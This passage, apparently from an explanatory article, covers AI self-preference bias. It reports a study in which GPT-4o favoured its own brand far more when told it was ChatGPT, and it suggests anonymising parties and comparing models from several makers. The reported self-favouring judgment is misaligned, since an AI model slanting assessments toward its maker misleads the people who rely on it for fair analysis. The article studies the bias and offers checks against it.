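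The preference seems to depend heavily on what the model is told about itself. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to match "GPT" or "Claude" with pleasant and unpleasant words. Without being told its identity, it favoured GPT 51% of the time, which is chance. It favoured GPT 91% of the time when told it was ChatGPT, and 0.4% when told it was Claude. Word-matching is very different from analysing a court ruling, and GPT-4o is now an old model.

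Observers who ask an AI assistant about one of these disputes can replace the parties' names with "the company" and "the agency", and put the same question to models from at least two makers. Details such as a $965 billion valuation will often reveal the company anyway. Finke and Casper suggest that journalists and researchers use several companies' models on political topics, or use none at all. Models from different makers may still share errors because they learned from much of the same news coverage, so their agreement should count for less than agreement between two people who have each read the filing.
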